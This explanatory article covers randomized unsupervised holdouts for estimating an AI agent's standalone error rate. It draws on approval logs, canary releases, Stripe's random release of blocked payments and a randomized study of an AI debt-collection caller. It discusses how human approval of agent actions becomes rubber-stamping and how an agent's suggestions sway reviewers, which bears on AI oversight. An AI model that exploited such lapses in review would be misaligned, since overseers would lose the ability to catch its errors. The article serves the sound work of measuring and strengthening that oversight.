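# Randomized unsupervised holdouts: measuring an AI agent's errors on a small random share of real cases before full rollout

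## What an unsupervised slice measures that approval logs cannot

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can write text and also take actions, such as running commands, changing records, sending messages or issuing refunds. Organizations that adopt one often start by having a person review each action before it happens. For example, the agent drafts a refund, and an employee approves, edits or rejects it. After some months the employee mostly clicks "approve", and somebody asks whether the review is still worth its cost. That depends on how often the agent would make mistakes if nobody checked, which the organization has never had a chance to observe.

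An unsupervised holdout estimates an agent's standalone error rate, which is the share of cases it gets wrong when nobody checks or corrects it before it acts. The organization draws a small random slice of low-stakes cases, lets the agent act on them without approval, and counts the errors. Reviewers still check all other cases.

### What an approval log contains

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a common form of approval in its customer guidance. The system pauses before a high-risk operation, a reviewer decides within a set time, and the system stores the decision with a timestamp and the reviewer's identity. The approval log is the collection of these decisions to approve, edit or reject what the agent proposed. It takes almost no extra effort to collect and soon covers thousands of cases, but it doesn't directly measure the agent's error rate.

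Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows why approval rates are a poor measure of an agent's errors. For a long time it asked the user by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports 97%. The remaining 3% in the second figure would measure how often the agent proposes something objectionable only if users reliably refused such proposals. For the August article, Anthropic had a research vendor run a test on 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

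(Anthropic published this to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the testers were working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own code. Real users may do better. They would have to do a great deal better before their approvals meant much.)

Even an attentive reviewer can be swayed by the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. 86% of the time, they chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favor. These were judgment calls with more than one reasonable answer, so the figure doesn't measure how often the analysts missed mistakes. But it does mean that when a log shows a reviewer agreeing with the agent, the agreement may be a result of the agent's influence.

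### A worked example

Suppose an agent drafts 10,000 replies to customers and 600 of them are wrong. Reviewers fix 480 and miss 120. They also change 300 drafts that were fine, out of taste or caution, without making them worse. Every wrong reply that goes out eventually comes to light. From its records, the organization can compute that reviewers changed 7.8% of the drafts and that 1.2% of the replies went out wrong, but it can't compute the agent's own error rate of 6%.

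| Quantity | Drafts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after review (the logged error rate) | 120 | 1.2% |
| Changed by a reviewer (the override rate) | 780 | 7.8% |
| Wrong as the agent wrote them (the standalone error rate) | 600 | 6.0% |

The logged error rate is accurate for the agent and reviewers together, but it is too low by a factor of five as a forecast of the agent's error rate without them. The override rate happens to be too high in this example, but it also depends on the reviewers. If they had been lazier, fixing only 100 of the wrong drafts and leaving all the correct ones alone, the override rate would have been 1% with the same agent.

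The log alone is consistent with any error rate from 1.2% to 9%. If every one of the 780 changes was needless, the agent got only 120 drafts wrong, the ones whose errors survived review, which is 1.2%. If every change was a true correction, it got 900 wrong, which is 9%. An organization could reasonably remove review at 1.2% and keep it at 9%, so the log isn't enough to make that decision.

Explicit models show the same dependence on reviewers. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on when companies can rely on an agent, assumes a success rate for human review and then varies it. Lowering that rate from 90% to 80%, with the same agents, increased the average share of cases sent to review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person.

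### Why not regrade the log?

Another approach is to keep the agent's original drafts and have experts grade all of them, including the ones that reviewers changed. In the example, this would find all 600 errors without exposing any customers to them. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops a version in which experts grade answers from a pilot, and the organization uses the grades to select a rule for which answers the AI may release alone, with a statistical limit on the error rate among them. The paper states that this works only if the grades cover the answers the rule would actually release.

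If an expert can tell from a draft whether it is right, an organization should probably have experts review drafts first, and it may not need an unsupervised slice at all.

Some errors show only in their consequences. An accurate reply may still drive the customer away, or a refusal may look correct until the customer produces a receipt. Once a reviewer has changed the draft, nobody finds out what would have happened if the original had been sent. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, treats it in criminal courts. If a judge requires cash bail from an arrestee, nobody observes whether that person would have committed a crime after release without conditions. More expert grading doesn't help, because the outcome never happened.

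Agents that work in many steps add a second difficulty, because reviewing one step can change the later ones. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that reviewing one tool call, meaning a request to outside software such as an order database, can change even how many more calls the agent makes before it stops. A log of reviewed work therefore includes situations the agent would never have reached on its own and omits some that it would have reached. A grader can mark every step in such a log correctly and still not learn how the unreviewed run would have ended.

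### How the slice works

The organization first sorts its cases into strata, groups defined in advance by features known before assignment, such as the amount at stake or the type of issue. It then decides which strata are eligible for the slice. Refunds under $20 might be eligible, for example, but not account closures. Cases in ineligible strata always get human review. A random number generator sends each eligible case either to a reviewer or into the slice. The organization sets and records the probability of entering the slice, called the assignment probability, beforehand. It might be 10% everywhere, or it could be 20% in one stratum and 2% in another. If the probabilities differ, the analyst has to weight the cases accordingly when combining them.

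Random assignment keeps anyone's judgment of a case from affecting whether it enters the slice, so apart from chance, the slice has the same mix of easy and hard cases as the eligible work. If supervisors instead picked cases that looked easy, or the agent skipped review whenever it reported high confidence, the slice would measure the error rate only for cases that seemed easy.

"Unsupervised" means that no person approves the action. Any automated check that will stay on after the rollout should also be on in the slice, because the organization wants the error rate of the system it will run. Somebody still has to grade the slice afterwards. If the graders are the same reviewers who caught 480 of 600 errors, and they are no better at spotting errors after the fact, they will find 80% of the errors in the slice too, and the estimate will be 4.8% instead of 6%. Complaints, reversals and a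 second grader help find the errors they miss.

With 1,000 of the 10,000 drafts in the slice and accurate grading, the expected count is 60 errors. The usual 95% interval for a proportion is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.06 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{1000}} \approx 0.06 \pm 0.015,$$

or roughly 4.5% to 7.5%. The log could only place the rate between 1.2% and 9%. The price is also easy to state: reviewers would have caught about 48 of those 60 errors, so the measurement sends about 48 extra wrong replies to customers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a wrong reply does to the person who gets it, which is the reason for starting with low stakes.

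If the slice contains no errors, the formula above gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate *p* is known exactly. We can instead find the highest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no errors. The chance of *n* correct cases in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. A clean slice of 300 cases is compatible with an error rate as high as about 1%, and a clean slice of 1,000 with a rate as high as about 0.3%.

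A small slice cannot rule out rare disasters. An error that occurs once in 10,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a slice of 1,000. Both calculations assume that errors arrive independently. If one misread policy document causes errors in forty replies in an afternoon, the real uncertainty is wider than the formula gives.

### Shadow running and canary releases

Two established practices are easily confused with an unsupervised slice. One is shadow running, in which the agent receives real cases and the organization records its output without acting on it. Staff handle the cases as before, and an analyst compares their handling with the agent's output. This is safe, and it can cover every case instead of a tenth of them, but it has the same limits as the regraded log. Nobody sees what the agent's actions would have caused, and in a conversation the comparison fails after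 the first message because the customer is replying to the employee, not the agent. Shadow running is a sensible step before a slice.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guidance on running reliable services, describes a practice from software operations called a canary release, which means putting a change live in only part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it before going further. Engineers send a small part of the traffic to the new version, compare it with the old one, and roll back if it does worse. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. An unsupervised slice limits damage in the same way, and it can also be stopped early if things go badly.

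A canary release usually tracks metrics that software collects automatically, such as response codes and delays. These can miss an agent's mistakes, because an agent that refunds the wrong order still returns a normal response code. Canary traffic also need not be randomized case by case. Google lists load-balancer weights and round-robin DNS, which hands out server addresses in rotation, among the ways to split it. A canary can also keep human review in place, since a company could release a new agent to 5% of customers and have an employee approve everything it does.

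A slice also takes longer than a canary release. *Canary Release*, an article on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, says a canary should finish in minutes or hours, while an A/B test, which compares two versions statistically, can need days to gather enough data. A slice is more like the A/B test, since the slice of 1,000 takes ten days at 100 sampled cases a day.

### How much agents already do alone

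Organizations are already deploying agents without waiting for such measurements. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' software. About 73% appeared to have some form of human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is best read as an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, but Anthropic also could not see any later review in customers' own systems. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the figures are less informative about refunds or medical records.

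New Claude Code users used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them had moved from approving each action to watching the agent work. The default has since changed, and from August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans run in auto mode, where a classifier checks each action instead of the user.

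Survey evidence covers more companies but is much less reliable. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports an August poll of 140 people by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already allow certain changes to live systems on automated checks alone, and another 24% are building toward it within a year. The combined share was 56%, down from 75% a month earlier, while the share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

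A drop of 19 points in a month is hard to take literally. Both polls drew on separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The August group contained more people with the final say on purchases, although the share fell among those people too, from 88% to 61%. Excluding organizations without agents leaves about 118 respondents, and even a true random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 9 points either way. The result also depends on which respondents are counted. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published in July, gave 66% of 157 organizations, while the corresponding share across all 140 August respondents is 47%. It seems safe to conclude that unreviewed changes are common and that opinion about them is unsettled. There is also reason for unease, since Plumb reports that 61% of respondents whose organizations test agents before deployment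 had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail customers within the past year.

Human review is rarest inside the AI companies themselves. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and staff read about 50 of them, which implies that people see around 0.0001% of the activity or less. Those 50 transcripts cannot be used on their own to estimate the agents' error rate, because a monitor selected them for looking suspicious.

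Unsupervised action is common, but very little of it is randomly selected. There are few published examples of the full design, in which an organization picks real cases at random and removes human approval from only those cases. The practical lessons have to come from precedents in payments, debt collection, customer service, medicine and software release, several of which either randomized cases or removed the reviewer, but not both.

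## Stripe: letting a random share of blocked payments through

Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, set the clearest precedent for an unsupervised slice years before companies deployed AI agents. A machine-learning model gave each payment a fraud score, and Stripe blocked the payments that scored too high. This stopped a lot of fraud, but nobody learned whether a particular blocked payment had been fraudulent. So Stripe began letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. Like an unsupervised holdout for an AI agent, this removed a safeguard from randomly chosen cases, but the safeguard was an automatic block rather than a human reviewer.

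### How blocking spoiled the data

Stripe usually learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder spots it on a statement and disputes it. Blocked payments never go through, so Stripe can't learn from disputes which of them were fraudulent. The company had recognized this problem by 2015, when Manapat warned in a conference abstract, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, that if the current model blocks some kinds of fraud more than others, any new model will be biased towards detecting the fraud that is left.

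*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, gives the example of a model that goes live at the end of 2013 and blocks every payment scoring above 50. It does well on the validation data, which are past payments kept out of training. A year later, the team trains a new model with the same features and algorithm, and it does much worse, first in validation and then in production. The first model had been blocking the fraud it was best at detecting for a year, so the new one had few examples of that fraud to learn from. Manapat says that changes in fraudsters' methods don't explain so large a drop. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another Stripe talk from 2018, Senthil Nathan says that new models would "forget" how to detect the fraud that earlier models had blocked.

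Stripe also couldn't tell how well the live model was working. Fraud teams track precision, the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent, and recall, the share of all fraud that the model blocks. Measuring either requires knowing which blocked payments were fraudulent. A merchant might complain that Stripe is turning away good customers and ask it to raise the blocking threshold from 50 to 70. Stripe wouldn't know how many payments scoring between 50 and 70 were fraudulent, because it blocked all of them.

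### Releasing 5%

The simplest remedy is to let each payment that the model would block go through with a 5% chance. Manapat works through an example with 1,000,000 payments:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent, among those let through | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Payments that each one stands for | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated fraud in the whole group | 10,000 | 80,000 |

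Precision comes straight from the released payments, since they are a random sample of everything the model would block:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{4{,}000}{5{,}000} = 80\%.$$

Recall takes one more step. Stripe released one in twenty of the high-scoring payments, so the 4,000 frauds stand for about 80,000. Another 10,000 scored below 50 and went through anyway. Therefore

$$\text{recall} = \frac{80{,}000}{80{,}000 + 10{,}000} \approx 89\%.$$

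An analyst who forgot the weights would divide 4,000 by 14,000 and conclude that the model catches only 29% of fraud. Without any releases, the data available for training would contain 10,000 frauds in 900,000 payments, or 1.1%, although the true share is 9%. Stripe therefore also counts each released payment twenty times when it trains or validates a new model.

Manapat calls these numbers "fake", so Stripe's real release rate may not have been 5%. The fraud rate is certainly unrealistic, since Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineering post from about 2023, puts fraud at around one in 1,000 payments. The example does show the method's drawback, which is that it lets through 4,000 fraudulent payments Stripe could have stopped. It also lets about 1,000 honest customers complete purchases that the model would have refused.

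### Why the weights work

Multiplying by twenty is a case of inverse probability weighting, which counts each sampled case as one divided by its assignment probability. Let $y_i$ be 1 if payment *i* is fraudulent and 0 if it isn't, let $p_i$ be the chance that Stripe lets it through, and let $R_i$ be 1 if it does go through and 0 otherwise. The estimate of total fraud is

$$\hat T = \sum_i \frac{R_i\, y_i}{p_i}.$$

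On average $R_i$ equals $p_i$, so the probabilities cancel:

$$E[\hat T] = \sum_i \frac{p_i\, y_i}{p_i} = \sum_i y_i.$$

This is the true total. Any one draw may land above or below it, but the method doesn't lean either way. (Recall is a ratio that has an estimate in its denominator, so it carries a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

The proof requires every $p_i$ to be above zero and to be the probability actually used. If Stripe never released payments scoring above 95, no weighting could make up for their absence. Stripe sets the probabilities itself and logs them with each payment, along with the score, the original decision and the action taken. An organization that samples some strata of an agent's work more heavily than others can weight its results the same way.

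One set of releases can answer many questions. Manapat shows this with a tiny example in which Stripe observes four payments. Two scored below 50 and have a weight of 1 each: an honest payment that scored 10 and a fraudulent one that scored 45. The other two are releases, an honest payment with a weight of 4 and a fraudulent one with a score of 65 and a weight of 5. The same four rows give results for three different thresholds:

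| Block above | Total weight blocked | Fraudulent weight blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

Four payments are far too few for a reliable estimate. With enough payments, though, Stripe can score any number of candidate models or thresholds on data it already has, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions it runs. Manapat says the idea came from a paper by researchers at Microsoft and Facebook on advertising, where a company sees clicks only on the ads its model selected.

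### Releasing fewer of the obvious frauds

A payment that scores 51 is borderline, while one that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud. Letting 5% of the near-certain fraud through costs a lot of money, and Stripe learns very little from it. Manapat refines the method by lowering the chance of release as the score rises, so that Stripe releases many payments at 51, fewer at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100. He imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for fraud it accepts on purpose and spends most of it near the threshold.

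Suppose the 100,000 high-scoring payments are split into two equal bands, and 62% of the lower band and 98% of the upper band are fraudulent, which keeps the total at 80,000 frauds. Releasing a flat 5% of payments lets 4,000 frauds through. Releasing 8% of the lower band and 1% of the upper band lets about 2,970 through. If the analyst multiplies the fraud share among each band's released payments by the band's known size, the standard error (typical chance error) of the estimated total is about 490 frauds with the flat rate and 480 with the varied rates. Stripe would estimate the total just as accurately while letting through about a quarter less fraud.

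It is easy to push this too far. If Stripe decides each release independently, the variance of the weighted total is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat T) = \sum_i y_i^2\,\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

A fraudulent payment with a 5% chance of release adds 19 to this sum, while one with a one-in-10,000 chance adds 9,999. The lower chance cuts the expected loss on the payment by a factor of 500 but raises its contribution to the variance by a factor of about 526.

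Stripe's first charts of precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window fluctuated wildly because single payments with weights as high as 10,000 were entering and leaving the window. In the example above, one fraudulent payment with that weight would raise the estimate of caught fraud from 80,000 to 90,000 in a day.

Manapat suggests bootstrapping to get error bars. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the observed payments, allowing repeats, and recalculates precision and recall. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how much the two figures vary. The method works well with millions of rows, but it can be misleading when a few weights are huge, because resampling can't add a rare type of payment that the original sample missed.

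These calculations also assume the cases are independent, but a fraudster may try one card ten times in a row, and the later attempts depend on what happened to the earlier ones. Manapat's answer is to randomize by checkout session, so that Stripe either lets every attempt in a session through or blocks them all.

### Waiting for the disputes

After Stripe releases a payment, the cardholder may take a week or two months to notice a fraud and dispute it. Manapat's team therefore leaves a buffer of about 60 days, so a model going live at the end of December uses no data from after October. Counting earlier makes fraud look rarer than it is. If only 70% of the disputes had arrived, Stripe would count 2,800 of the 4,000 frauds among the released payments, and precision would appear to be 56% instead of 80%.

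The delay is itself a problem because fraud keeps changing. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, a 2026 summary of Stripe's public engineering material, reports that retraining the same model on newer data improves recall by up to half a percentage point per month. Stripe partly avoids the wait by using early proxy signals, including real-time feedback from the banks that issue the cards, as Emily Sands, its head of data and AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a 2025 podcast interview.

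An organization testing an agent would face the same choice. It might learn within days whether a customer reopened a ticket, but could need months to learn whether the customer left. The early signal is useful only if someone later checks how well it predicted which customers left.

### What Stripe does now

It isn't clear whether Stripe still releases payments at random. Senthil Nathan's 2018 abstract says the company had tried two approaches to the problem and found one more effective, but it doesn't name either one. ByteByteGo says only that Stripe has developed proprietary techniques for estimating what would have happened to blocked payments.

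Stripe must have some such technique, because it reports that Radar, its fraud product, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, a figure that can't be calculated from completed payments alone. The post doesn't explain the method. The figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. If fraud, including blocked attempts, is one in 1,000 payments, then a million payments contain about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments that Radar blocks by mistake. Even if Radar caught every fraud, only half of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent. Stripe's *Fraud prevention and risk management vendor RFP template*, a 2026 guide for companies choosing a fraud vendor, tells them to ask for false positive rates measured in production instead of projections.

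Sands also describes what Stripe calls soft blocks. When a payment looks doubtful, Stripe can ask the customer to confirm their identity with the bank instead of refusing the payment. This check lets most honest customers through and stops most fraudsters, so Stripe sees more outcomes without accepting as much fraud. It doesn't fully replace random release, because Stripe can't tell whether a customer who gives up at the extra step was honest.

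### Random loans

Lenders have the same problem, because they never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally reject. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of 39,579 normally accepted loans.

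The data also include 18,047 rejected applications, but the data set can't reflect Monedo's usual mix of accepted and rejected applicants. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall default rate would be only 58%, not 66%. The paper puts Monedo's past acceptance rates at 20% to 40%, so the data set presumably leaves out many rejections. At an acceptance rate of 30%, about 78% of rejected applicants would have had to default for the overall rate to reach 66%.

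Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to test statistical methods meant to work without random approvals. They found that guessing the outcomes of rejected applications does little to improve a scoring model, though better evaluation methods help more. Their discussion of reweighting also applies to approval logs. An analyst can estimate each applicant's chance of acceptance and weight the accepted applicants accordingly, but the result is biased if the estimates are wrong. They will be wrong if staff sometimes overrode the score because of something missing from the data, such as a court judgment. Reviewers of an agent's work often rely on unrecorded information in the same way. Random assignment avoids the problem because the organization sets the probabilities itself.

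### How far the comparison with agents goes

An approval log has the same gap as Stripe's data wherever a reviewer changed a draft. An organization could copy Stripe's method exactly by having reviewers check every draft, then sending out a random share of the ones they wanted to change, unedited. In the earlier example, reviewers changed 780 of 10,000 drafts, and 480 of those were actually wrong. Sending 10% of the 780 unedited would release 78 drafts, about 48 of them wrong. Weighting those 48 by ten gives 480, and adding the 120 errors that reviewers missed gives the correct total of 600, or 6%.

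This design has a margin of error of about ±0.8 percentage points, compared with ±1.5 for a slice of 1,000, and both designs send about 48 extra wrong replies to customers. But the organization would be sending replies that an employee had just marked as wrong, which is much harder to defend than overriding a fraud score. The design would also save no reviewing time during the test.

Stripe's method doesn't carry over directly to an agent that takes several steps. A payment needs only one yes-or-no decision, but reviewing one of an agent's steps can change the later ones. If each action had a separate 50% chance of skipping review, only one ten-action run in 1,024 would go entirely unreviewed. To learn how unreviewed runs end, the organization has to randomize whole runs, much as Manapat randomizes whole checkout sessions.

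Stripe also has an advantage in finding its errors. A cardholder who sees a purchase they didn't make on their statement has good reason to report it, and the bank has a procedure for doing so. But if an AI agent wrongly refuses a customer a $15 refund, the customer may just give up, and the case will look like a success unless someone grades it later.

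## A Chinese lender: an AI caller on a random share of overdue debts

Stripe switched off an automatic safeguard. A Chinese online lender went further and had an AI phone randomly chosen borrowers who had missed a payment, a job that people normally do. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the company's records to compare the AI's results with those of human callers.

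This study is the closest published match to an unsupervised slice, because the lender assigned cases at random and let the AI handle its calls entirely on its own. But the comparison group got a human caller rather than an AI with a human reviewer, and the study measured money collected rather than mistakes, so it can't give a standalone error rate. It does show how much less money the lender collected after a few days of unsupervised AI calls, and how much of that loss people could recover afterwards.

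The lender makes unsecured loans, mostly at 24% a year, and had around 10 million active users at the end of 2022. It starts phoning borrowers on the second day after a missed due date. It has more than 2,000 human callers and added AI callers in 2018 to cope with the volume and save on wages.

The AI worked from a script. It confirmed the borrower's name, stated the debt and asked for payment within two hours. Then it sorted the reply into one of seven categories, such as agreeing, asking for more time or claiming to have paid already, and gave a prepared answer. Its voice was obviously synthetic. In one transcript, a friend says the borrower will be in detention for about ten more days and asks how to pass on a message, and the AI recommends the mobile app.

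These systems date from 2021 and 2022, so the size of their shortfall poorly predicts how much a current language model would collect. The test's design and the way the losses developed over time are more useful today.

### Which debts the AI handled

The lender's rules depended on how often the borrower had been late and how much was left to pay:

| Overdue debt | Who called |
|---|---|
| First late payment | Humans |
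| Later late payment, with at most 300 yuan (about $42) of principal left or at most 20 yuan overdue | AI, nearly always for good |
| Larger second late payment, random 10% each month | For half, AI on days 2 to 5 and humans from day 6; for the other half, humans throughout |
| Larger second late payment, remaining 90% | AI or humans, with odds that varied by case; humans took over from the AI by day 6 |
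| Larger third or later late payment | The same kind of first caller as for the second |

The AI was already handling many cases outside the random tenth, so this was not a trial before a rollout. The lender set the tenth aside for testing and monitoring, and every case in it had the same even chance of going to the AI. In the other 90%, the AI got more of some kinds of debt than others, so a simple comparison would mix up the effect of the caller with differences between the debts. An analyst who knows each case's odds of going to the AI can correct for this with weights, as Stripe does. Choi and colleagues say the results in the 90% were similar, but don't report them.

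They also leave out larger third and later late payments. If AI calls affect who falls behind again, the borrowers who reappear after AI calls differ as a group from those who reappear after human calls, and comparing them would no longer be a fair test. Only the first random assignment avoids this problem.

That left 147,424 cases, less than 1% of the 22 million overdue debts in the data. The two halves were nearly identical at the start, averaging 1,524 yuan overdue in the AI group and 1,522 in the other.

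### Four days of AI calls

Choi and colleagues add up what each borrower paid towards the missed payment, including late fees, and divide the total by the amount originally overdue. They discount later payments at 24% a year, so a borrower who owes 100 yuan and pays it on day 30 counts as having paid about 98. The averages cover every case in each group, including borrowers who never answered the phone.

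| Up to day | AI first, then humans | Humans throughout | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 12.1 |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 0.8 |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 0.7 |

After four days of calls, the AI was 12 points behind the humans, having collected about a quarter less. People then took over the AI's cases and recovered most of the difference. Between days 5 and 10, they collected 22 points from those cases, compared with 12.5 from the cases humans had handled from the start.

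Human takeover therefore limited the loss but didn't eliminate it. The gap was 0.8 points after a month and almost the same after a year. The 95% interval for the one-year gap is roughly 0.3 to 1.0 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The lender lost about 10 yuan ($1.50) on an average debt, or about 775,000 yuan ($110,000) across the roughly 74,000 cases that went to the AI, before counting the wages it saved.

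Detecting the gap that remained after a year took a very large test. With a tenth as many cases, the 12-point gap on day 5 would still have been clear, at about sixteen times its standard error, but the gap after a year would have been only about 1.3 times its standard error, well within the range of chance. An organization running a test that small could easily have concluded that its staff had repaired all the damage.

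The lender also upgraded the AI several times during the study and assigned cases at random between the versions in use. By day 5, the fourth version had collected 3 points more than the first. On day 6, when humans took over, the difference shrank to 1.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. The better AI had mostly collected money that human callers would otherwise have collected a day later. Choi and colleagues also found no sign that the better AI reduced the lasting loss.

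### Payments missed in the following year

Borrowers in the AI group also missed more of their later payments. In that group, 62.7% missed their next monthly payment, compared with 60.4% of the borrowers whom only humans had called, a difference of 2.3 points. The difference persisted through each of the next twelve payments and was 1.3 points for the twelfth.

The harm over the year may not come from four days of calls alone, because a borrower who fell behind again on a larger debt got the same kind of first caller as before. Members of the AI group could therefore hear from the AI repeatedly. The 2.3 points for the next payment are largely unaffected by these repeat calls, but the later figures reflect a policy of calling with AI first whenever a borrower is late.

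Choi and colleagues suggest that contact with an AI alienates borrowers from the company. They doubt another explanation, that an AI call makes the lender seem less serious about collecting, because they find it hard to believe that this impression would last through 355 days of human calls. That argument works for borrowers who still owed money, but the AI group had paid 39% of its overdue money by day 5, before humans took over. Borrowers who paid in those days may have learned only that being late leads to a call from an AI.

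(Consumers may not resent the machine in general. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, conclude that AI communication can reduce stigma without diminishing trust, though they advise care where a situation calls for empathy.)

Choi and colleagues examined whether a weak start with a human caller did the same damage as a start with an AI. Borrowers first called by a human on a weekend paid 1.5 points less on day 2 than those first called on a weekday, and borrowers who started with a less experienced caller paid 1.1 points less. Both gaps closed within days, which the researchers take as a hint that AI contact is uniquely damaging.

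The hint is weak. About 8% of the AI's day-2 shortfall remained after a year. If 8% of the weekend shortfall had remained too, that would be about 0.1 points. The margin of error on the one-year weekend comparison is several times larger, so the comparison couldn't have detected an effect of that size. Choi and colleagues say they can't rule out similar lasting damage from a human who is as ineffective as the AI.

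### Debts around 300 yuan

The random test always ended on day 5, so it couldn't show what would happen if the AI kept a case permanently. The small debts give some idea. The lender didn't assign them at random, but its 300-yuan cutoff allows regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary cutoff.

A borrower who owes 299 yuan is probably much like one who owes 301, but the one who owes 299 gets an AI caller almost permanently, while the other gets human callers from day 6 at the latest. The analyst fits a line to repayment on each side of the 300-yuan cutoff and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. If nothing else changes at 300 yuan, the gap is the effect of the different treatment.

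| Up to day | AI, nearly always for good | Humans by day 6 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8% | 20.6% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 41.8% | 46.8% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 58.1% | 65.8% | 7.8 |
| 30 | 73.3% | 82.4% | 9.2 |
| 90 | 80.0% | 86.4% | 6.5 |
| 360 | 82.8% | 87.5% | 4.6 |

Here the gap kept growing after day 5, reached 9 points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year. It narrowed partly because human callers made fewer calls, while the AI kept calling each remaining borrower almost twice a day. The final loss was more than six times as large as in the random test.

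The method would fail if borrowers could choose their side of the cutoff. The lender never published the rule, so borrowers had no reason to try, but debts cluster at round numbers. Choi and colleagues count 2,042 cases within half a yuan at or below the cutoff and 1,317 within half a yuan above it. Similar clusters appear at 200 and 400 yuan, where the rule doesn't change and repayment shows no jump. Leaving out every case within 2 yuan of the cutoff makes little difference to the estimate. The estimate depends somewhat on how wide a range of debts is included. Doubling the range raises the one-month gap from 9.2 to 10.5 points.

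The early rows of the table understate the AI's shortfall because the AI also made some of the first calls on debts just above 300 yuan. The paper gives the AI's share of those cases on days 2 and 3 as 80% in one place and 20% in another. The lower figure is more plausible, because if the AI had handled 80% of the cases and done as well as it did below 300 yuan, the human callers would have needed to collect about 36% on day 2 to produce the average of 20.6%. With a 20% share, they would have needed about 22%.

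### Borrowers who fared differently

The credit score results are the most awkward finding for an organization planning its own random test. The lender scores every late borrower from 1 to 10, where 1 means the highest risk of default. In the random test, low scorers seemed the safest to give to the AI because they had the smallest initial and lasting shortfalls. High scorers had the largest lasting shortfall.

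Among the small debts that stayed with the AI, high scorers again had the larger shortfall at first, but it soon shrank to about 2 points. The shortfall for low scorers kept growing for about a month and ended up the largest. Choi and colleagues suggest that good payers mostly need a reminder, which the AI can give, while riskier borrowers find repayment costly and need persuading.

A lender that used the four-day test to choose candidates for permanent AI handling would therefore have picked the group most likely to suffer from it. (The debts in the two comparisons also differed in size, so time with the AI may not be the whole explanation. But both began with the larger shortfall among high scorers and parted ways later, which is what one would expect if time mattered.)

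The human advantage also varied with debt size. Just above 300 yuan, it was about 5 points on day 2, allowing for the AI's probable 20% share. In the random test, where the average overdue payment was around ten times as large, it was 8.8 points. Weighting by yuan instead of by borrower raises that to 11 points, because larger debts had larger gaps. After a year, though, the damage was greatest among overdue payments of 800 to 1,500 yuan, not the largest ones.

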